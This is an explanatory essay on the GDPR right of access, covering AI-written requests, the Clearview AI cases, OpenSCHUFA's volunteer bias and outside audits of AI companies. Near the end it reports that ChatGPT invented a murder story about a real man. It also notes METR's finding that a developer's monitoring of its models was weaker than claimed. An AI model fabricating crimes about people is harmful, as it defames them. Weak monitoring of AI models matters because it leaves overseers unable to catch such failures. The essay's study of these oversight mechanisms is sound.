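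There are few figures on the cost of answering access requests. In a survey published in 2020 by the research firm Gartner, companies estimated that answering a request by hand cost them about 1,400 dollars on average. Individual requests can differ greatly from that average. Searching a newsletter list takes little work, but for 20 years of an employee's e-mails, staff may have to read thousands of messages and remove other people's data. German employers object to requests for files of this kind when dismissed staff use them to raise their severance pay. Such requests are useful in negotiations because they are expensive to answer.

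Not all figures on request volume support the companies. The British regulator received 15,848 complaints about access requests in the year to March 2023, but these mostly reflect people's unhappiness with the answers they got or did not get. In the EDPB's 2024 survey, many controllers reported very few requests. The burden probably falls mainly on employers, banks, large platforms and some companies that serial claimants have targeted. A general change to the right of access is therefore a poorly targeted remedy.

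The main objection to a purpose test is that nobody can observe a requester's purpose. Most people have several, and a requester who learns about the test will write that she wants to check whether the company uses her data lawfully, which is partly true for nearly everyone. A test based on stated purposes would then mainly stop people who explain themselves honestly. If companies investigate requesters' real purposes, they will collect more personal data about them. A shared list of suspected abusers, or software that scores how suspicious a request looks, would also produce an inference about the requester that she could ask to see.

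The clause would also weaken a check on organisations that have more information than the people they judge. *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), by René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten, argues for collective requests. Participants in the study sent more than a hundred requests to organisations and shared the replies. Each participant learned little from their own requests, and the researchers found widespread violations of the law. Comparing replies to similar requests made it easier to judge whether an answer was adequate and whether the organisation used data lawfully.

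Research of this kind consists of many similar requests, sent partly for a common purpose. A company could object to such requests under the Commission's proposal. The February draft protects them better, because its test is whether one person sends an excessive number of requests with the sole intent of doing harm. A thousand drivers who each send the same template would not meet that test, although answering them all could cost the platform a great deal.

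A person whose request is refused can still complain to a supervisory authority or sue, so supporters of the Commission's approach can argue that critics overestimate the damage. But the ordinary requester has no lawyer, and several earlier disputes lasted years. The burden of proof therefore matters more than the exact definition of abuse. Companies will rarely refuse if they must prove an abusive intention, but if they need only a reasonable suspicion, they can refuse and wait to see who complains.

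### Requests written by AI

Anyone can now ask a chatbot to write an access request. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), guidance published on 11 November for organisations in the UK, describes such requests as often long, repetitive and too broad. They may ask for metadata of little value, mix several kinds of request, or cite foreign laws and court cases that do not exist.

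The regulator says an organisation must treat requests written with AI like any other. Errors do not make a request invalid if it is clear that someone wants their personal data, since people can also get the law wrong without AI. The organisation may ask what the person means, extend the deadline if the request is complex, and consider whether it is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

AI also creates risks for the person whose data are requested. A chatbot may invent a postal address, and an organisation that sends a medical file there causes a data breach. A fraudster can use AI to forge an identity document or a letter of authority. The ICO therefore advises organisations to check addresses against their own records and to contact the person directly if a letter of authority looks false.

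AI-written requests make the Commission's rule on broad requests more attractive to companies and riskier for requesters. A letter written by a model that was told to be thorough will tend to request all of the person's data, so a company could call many such letters overly broad. The GDPR's preamble already offers a milder solution by letting a controller that holds a lot of data about someone ask which data they want. On the EDPB's reading, the controller must still provide everything if the person insists. AI also makes a purpose test easier to evade, because a chatbot will add the right purpose to any letter.

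British law instead limits how much searching a controller must do. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, people are entitled only to what the controller can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search". British courts had already recognised this limit before the Act. The EDPB accepts no such general limit in the EU.

If Ines, the translator looking for herself in a language model's training data, lived in the UK, a text search for her e-mail address and old username would probably be reasonable, because a computer can do it in hours. Running thousands of test prompts to find out what the model memorised about her might not be reasonable. The developer would not have to guess why she was asking, and it would not matter whether she was a worried patient or a journalist.

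The British rule addresses the burden of requests more directly than a purpose test does. Its weakness is that the organisation makes the first judgement about how far to search, and the requester cannot see where it stopped. An employer might search its staff database but not managers' chat messages, which may contain the remark an employee wants to contest. The rule would be easier to defend if organisations had to list the systems they searched and those they left out, so that requesters could dispute the omissions.

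The UK has kept "manifestly unfounded or excessive". An earlier government planned to replace "manifestly unfounded" with "vexatious", but its bill lapsed before the 2024 election and the 2025 Act did not revive the change. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, British courts are not bound by Brillen Rottler but may take it into account. The firm finds the ICO's general guidance largely in line with the ruling, since under that guidance a malicious request may already be "manifestly unfounded". But the guidance does not make clear that a first request can be excessive.

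## Clearview AI and OpenSCHUFA: what access requests show outsiders

Some people send access requests mainly to find out how a system treats everyone. Two well-known cases concern Clearview AI, an American company that runs a search engine for faces, and SCHUFA's credit scores. A few people individually asked Clearview for their data and passed the replies to journalists and regulators. In 2018, thousands of volunteers pooled their SCHUFA credit files in a project called OpenSCHUFA so that analysts could compare them.

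### How Clearview finds a face

Clearview's crawlers search public web pages for faces and copy the images that contain them, along with other information, according to the summary of the British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The CNIL's *Facial recognition: 20 million euros penalty against CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) explains that the crawlers take any image that can be viewed without logging in and also extract images from online videos.

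A face-search engine uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train the network on photos of known people until photos of the same person give more similar vectors than photos of different people. When a client uploads a photo, the engine compares its vector with all the stored ones. Clearview's clients get back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. According to noyb, the company claims to have more than 60 billion photos.

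Wrong matches are hard to avoid in a database of this size. Suppose the engine mistakes two different people for the same person once in ten million comparisons. Clearview had about 3 billion photos in early 2020, so a single search would have produced about 300 wrong matches. The company can reduce this number by showing only the closest results, but then it will miss some photos of the right person.

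### What people received

In January 2020 The New York Times revealed what Clearview was doing. Later that month the journalist Anna Merlan asked the company for her data under California's new privacy law, as she described in Vice. Clearview replied that it could search only by image, so she had to send a clear photo of herself and an identity document to find out whether it already had images of her.

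About a month later she received a PDF with photos of herself from around 2004 to 2019 and an index of where Clearview had found them. Many came from other websites rather than directly from social media, including one that copies Instagram and one run by a conspiracy theorist who had written about her. Deleting a photo from Instagram would therefore not have removed it from Clearview. In its reply, Clearview described its users as law enforcement, security and anti-trafficking professionals, but it would not publish a full list of them.

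Matthias Marx, a member of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, learned more because Clearview made mistakes. EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021) describes his case. He sent Clearview a photo and ignored its demand for an identity document, but it still replied with two photos of him. In February 2020 it confirmed that it had deleted the photo he had sent, but in May it sent him new search results he had not asked for, so it had apparently kept the photo. The new results included eight photos of other people.

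The second reply is good evidence that the engine returned the wrong people and that Clearview had falsely confirmed the deletion. It also shows a danger of careless answers, because the company sent a stranger eight people's photos without checking who he was. But it does not show how often the engine is wrong, because Clearview may have used a looser cut-off for Marx's request than for police searches, and he could not see either cut-off.

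### From one request to a fine

Marx complained to Hamburg's data protection authority, which first rejected the complaint because it thought the GDPR did not apply. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and Clearview argued that it offered only a snapshot of photos on the internet. After further submissions, the authority asked the company 17 questions under threat of penalties. In January 2021 it rejected Clearview's argument because the search results covered a period of time and linked each photo to its source. It also reasoned that clients could use the results for profiling.

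In May 2021 noyb, Privacy International, the Hermes Center and the Greek group Homo Digitalis filed coordinated complaints against Clearview (Homo Digitalis, 2022). The Greek complaint concerned Marina Zacharopoulou, who had asked Clearview in March what data it held on her. Her unsatisfied request led the Greek data protection authority to examine the company's practices as a whole (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*).

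| Authority | What started the case | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hamburg, 2021 | Marx's complaint | Delete his biometric profile |
| Greece, 2022 | Zacharopoulou's complaint | 20 million euros; stop processing and delete the data of people in Greece |
| France, 2022 | Complaints from individuals and Privacy International | 20 million euros; stop processing without a legal basis and delete the data of people in France |
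| Austria, 2023 | One person's complaint | Delete that person's data and appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands, 2024 | The authority's own investigation and several complaints | 30.5 million euros and four orders to end the violations |

Italy also fined Clearview 20 million euros in 2022. The access requests prompted the legal case and also formed part of it. According to the EDPB's summary, the Dutch authority found that Clearview had left two requests unanswered and had not made it possible for people in the Netherlands to use their right of access. The CNIL objected that the company gave access only to data from the previous twelve months, allowed only two requests a year, and answered some requests only partly or not at all.

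The Hamburg and Austrian orders protected only the person who complained. A noyb lawyer said in IAPP's *Austria's DPA rules on Clearview AI's data processing* that Clearview's processing seems to be illegal only if someone complains about it. Even the complainant's protection may not last. To keep Marx out of its results, Clearview would have to keep a vector of his face so that it could recognise him whenever a crawler found a new photo. Clearview promised Merlan only that images of her would no longer appear in search results.

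### Fines that nobody collects

In November 2021, the French regulator, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to comply, but the company did not answer, even after two reminders, according to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee no SAN-2022-019* (2022). The CNIL then imposed the fine, and when Clearview again sent no proof of compliance, it added a penalty of 5.2 million euros (EDPB, *Facial recognition*, 2023). DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the Dutch authority did not expect Clearview to pay the Dutch fine either.

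According to noyb, Clearview AI has ignored roughly 100 million euros in European fines without challenging them in court. European authorities have not found a way to enforce their decisions against the US-based company. In October 2025, noyb therefore filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face prison and might risk arrest when travelling to Europe.

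Clearview has contested a fine in court only in the UK. The British regulator, the ICO, fined it 7.5 million pounds in May 2022. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that a tribunal annulled the decision in October 2023. The tribunal found that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but were not of a kind the law regulates. The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring people in the UK and that serving foreign police and government agencies does not exempt it.

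Clearview appealed, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the issues as described by Privacy International, which supports the regulator. The judges have to decide whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK. If it does, Privacy International says, the appeal fails. If not, they have to decide whether Clearview's work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether that work falls outside the law's scope because the clients are foreign states.

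Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026) in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. That is a reason to examine the order's scope, but a weak one for concluding that the regulator had no power to issue it. The court had not announced a decision by early December. If the regulator wins, the lower tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified.

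A US federal appeals court has set aside a settlement between Clearview and people whose photos it had used. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the deal's benefits were so "meager" that a representative of the nationwide group should have had to agree to it first.

According to the Chaos Computer Club, Marx is now suing the Hamburg authority because he believes it is doing nothing effective about PimEyes, a different face-search engine.

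### What OpenSCHUFA found

Clearview's reply to one person's access request could show that it had scraped Europeans' photos. One credit file reveals little about how SCHUFA scores people, so OpenSCHUFA collected many files. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, and Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, which campaigns for open data, started the crowdfunded project in early 2018.

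Volunteers requested a free copy of their SCHUFA file, photographed or scanned the main table, and uploaded it. AlgorithmWatch's *OpenSCHUFA* lists the optional questions they were asked, including age, gender, country of birth, income, postcode, recent moves and missed payments. Analysts needed these answers to look for discrimination, because they had to know who had received which score.

The project's online tool generated 100,000 access requests in Germany in ten months, more than 30,000 of them to SCHUFA (Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, 2018). A little over 3,000 people donated their files, so about nine in ten SCHUFA requests did not lead to a donation. Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 files. They first had to turn the uploaded documents into structured data, which took a long time, according to waackph's *Case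 study about the influence of social dimensions on solvency scores*, a project that later reused the data.

AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports that some people had rather poor ratings although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts. It also reports that scores depended on which version of the scoring model a company used. In one case they differed by up to 10 percent between versions 2 and 3, and some companies apparently still used version 2. A person's chance of getting a contract could therefore depend on whether the company had updated its model.

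AlgorithmWatch took this as a sign that SCHUFA itself found version 2 lacking. That is plausible, but a bureau may also update a model because borrowers' behaviour has changed.

The volunteers' files could not show whether the poor ratings were wrong. SCHUFA scores people by comparison group, so checking a rating would require records of how similar people later paid. SCHUFA has these records, but the files do not include them.

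The project also failed to reconstruct the formula, as Kreditwesen, a German banking publication, pointed out. Two thousand files are few for this purpose, at most eight for each of the 250 or more criteria that Blasek counted. If one person in a hundred has a certain kind of entry, 2,000 files contain about 20 examples, and those 20 people also differ in many other ways.

SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers. Germany's justice minister then called on the company to be more transparent. SCHUFA published its criteria more than seven years later, after several court cases, so it is hard to say how much OpenSCHUFA contributed.

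### Why volunteers distort an error rate

The journalists stressed that their files were not representative. People who suspect that something is wrong have more reason to request and donate their files, so an audit based on volunteers can greatly overstate how often a system makes mistakes.

In an invented country, a credit bureau has files on a million people, and 5 percent of the files contain a serious error. A campaign asks people to donate their files. Of the 50,000 people with an error, 1.2 percent take part, compared with 0.2 percent of the other 950,000. The rate is higher among people with errors because some of them have had unexplained refusals.

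| | People in the country | Volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With an error | 50,000 | 600 |
| Without an error | 950,000 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| Error rate | 5 percent | 24 percent |

A newspaper that reported errors in a quarter of all credit files would overstate the error rate almost fivefold, even though every file it had seen was genuine.

More volunteers would not bring the estimate closer to the true rate. Going from 2,500 files to 25,000 would cut the usual margin of error from about 1.7 percentage points either way to 0.5, but this margin only measures chance, and the estimate would still centre on 24 percent. A random sample of 1,000 files would do much better, since it would contain about 50 errors and its estimate would normally fall between 3.6 and 6.4 percent.

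Analysts can correct for differences they know about. If young people are overrepresented, they can give each young volunteer's file less weight. But they cannot correct in this way for the fact that, within each age group, people with errors volunteer more often. They can only calculate what the true rate would be under different assumptions:

true rate = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

Here s is the error rate among volunteers, and k is how many times likelier people with an error are to volunteer than people without one. For s = 24 percent, the results are:

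| k | True error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 39 percent |
| 1 | 24 percent |
| 2 | 14 percent |
| 6 | 5 percent |
| 10 | 3 percent |

The first row is plausible because a bureau might make more mistakes about people with serious debts, who may be ashamed to share their files, and about recent immigrants, who may never hear of the campaign. The donated files don't show which row is right, so an honest article would give a range or no overall rate.

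Some results do not depend on who volunteers. The 600 files prove that at least 600 people have an error, and a regulator can act on that. Comparing two scores for the same person also shows that the versions can differ, though not by how much on average. Organisers can reduce the bias by recruiting people before anyone knows what their file contains, but someone who has just lost a contract may still be keener to join. The estimates of Uber drivers' lost earnings have the same weakness.

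### How often organisations answer

An audit built on access requests also depends on organisations replying in full. Mahieu and colleagues tested this in a study of collective requests. Seven people, two of them researchers on the project, sent 106 requests under the Dutch law that preceded the GDPR, 65 to public bodies and 41 to private organisations. They asked each what data it held, where the data came from, why it was used and who received it.

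About 80 percent of the requests eventually got an answer, and about half got one within the legal deadline of four weeks. Thirty replies came only after one or two reminders. A third of the responses contained the person's actual data, and another 15 percent listed only categories, such as "medical data" from a health insurer. Only 22 percent of the organisations answered every question, and only 10 percent were specific about both the data and the recipients.

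Comparing replies helps outsiders judge them. Amsterdam's Schiphol airport told four participants in identical words that it held no data about them, although one had asked about a particular flight and another about its Wi-Fi tracking. Earlier researchers, who had seen only one reply from Schiphol, had considered it rather good. The Dutch employee insurance agency also denied using a participant's data, but it sent her many pages after she pointed out that, according to its own website, it records the work and income of every employee in the country.

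When participants asked for particular data in their first letter, only 3 of 16 organisations addressed that request, but almost all of the 13 follow-up letters got an individual answer. Participants rated the completeness of the replies 2.1 on average, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

The sample was small, and participants chose most of the organisations themselves, so these percentages do not describe Dutch organisations in general. The participants also had a template, regular contact with the researchers and reminders to send, so people acting alone would probably have got less. Mahieu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Norris and others that monitored 184 requests in several European countries and found restrictive practices at seven of ten mobile phone companies.

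For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. Depending on the round, 19 to 26 percent of the companies could not be reached or did not reply, and 15 to 53 percent fulfilled the request. Compliance fell between the start of the GDPR and the last round. The researchers posed as ordinary users, which makes their results more informative than the EDPB's 2024 survey, in which controllers described their own compliance.

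### Who can use the right

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy". They argue that rights such as access and explanation leave each person to discover a problem, understand it and fight it, and that most people lack the time, money and expertise. The people most harmed by a system often have the least of these. Edwards and Veale would shift more of this work to those who build the systems, for instance by requiring them to assess the risks in advance.

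The Clearview cases largely support this criticism. Merlan is an investigative journalist, Marx belongs to a hacker association, and Zacharopoulou is a member of a digital rights group that represented her. Someone the police wrongly arrested because of a false match would probably not know that a search engine had been involved. In the Dutch study, only one participant had used the right before, and none complained to the regulator when an organisation did not reply.

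The best answer is that one capable person can act for many others. Zacharopoulou's request led to an order covering everyone in Greece. A group can also compare the replies its members receive, as participants in the Dutch study did with Schiphol's. *Harnessing the collective potential of GDPR access rights* (Mahieu and Ausloos, 2020) collects around 30 cases in which organisations, journalists and individuals used the right this way.

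Collective use of access rights reduces the burden but does not remove it. Each OpenSCHUFA volunteer still had to request a file, wait for it, photograph it and upload it, and most people who requested a file never donated it. *Amplifying Privacy* (Asghari, van Biemen and Warnier, 2021) notes that studies based on pooled requests are hard to run because access is an individual right, and presents a method in which people delegate their requests to researchers. The Commission's proposed limits on requests could make such studies harder.

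A group that files access requests also depends on a data protection authority to act on what it finds. Mahieu and Ausloos themselves describe most authorities as under-resourced and say that many blatant infringements go unpunished. After years of collective work against Clearview, the company still had not paid its fines, and volunteers cannot change that by sending more requests.

### Other outside checks on AI systems

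Regulators can see much more than a requester, and earlier. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, for example, is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, which it keeps separate from formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily discuss products with the Commission before launching them in Europe, so it can influence their design.

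Early supervision can prevent harm to people who would never send an access request. But it works only with companies that cooperate, and it cannot catch errors that first appear when the system is in use.

The authority's formal sanctions take effect slowly. *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (The Irish Times, September 2026) reported that it had imposed about 4.5 billion euros in fines and collected barely 20 million, because a court must confirm a fine before it becomes payable. The companies it fined are mostly using their right to appeal, whereas Clearview ignored its fines.

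Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives researchers another way to get data from platforms. They apply to a national authority, which checks their independence and plans for protecting the data, and then asks the platform to provide access. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as effects on elections or minors, and researchers must publish their results free of charge. The procedure has been available since October 2025.

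A researcher could ask a platform for a random sample of accounts, which would avoid the volunteer problem. But the law covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would not have helped with SCHUFA and does not cover the software Marta's staffing agency uses. A platform can also ask the authority to change a request that would reveal trade secrets.

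Since autumn 2026, some AI companies have let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

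Access to unpublished material can change an evaluator's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from its models in October 2026, examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But these evaluators mostly study whether models could cause large-scale harm, and the company has to invite them.

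| Check | Who starts it | What it sees | May it publish? | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access request | The data subject | Their own data and sometimes the logic | Yes, if the requester chooses | People who do not ask, and overall error rates |
| Irish supervision of AI | The company and the authority, voluntarily | Plans for products before launch | The authority decides what to publish | Companies that stay away, and errors after launch |
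| Research under the Digital Services Act | A researcher, with an authority's approval | Platform data for an approved project | It must | Smaller services and most AI systems outside platforms |
| Embedded evaluators | The AI company, by agreement | Internal information within an agreed scope | Yes, subject to redactions and sometimes delays | Most harm to individuals, and companies that invite nobody |

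These checks can miss cases like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's. He found the murder story ChatGPT invented about him by typing in his own name, which a regulator reviewing the product before launch would have had no reason to try. An access request can confirm one such answer if the company still has the conversation, but it can't show how many other people the model has invented crimes about. Embedded evaluators could estimate that by asking the model about a random sample of people with no public profile and counting the invented crimes. The test doesn't require those people's files, but the company would have to agree to include it.
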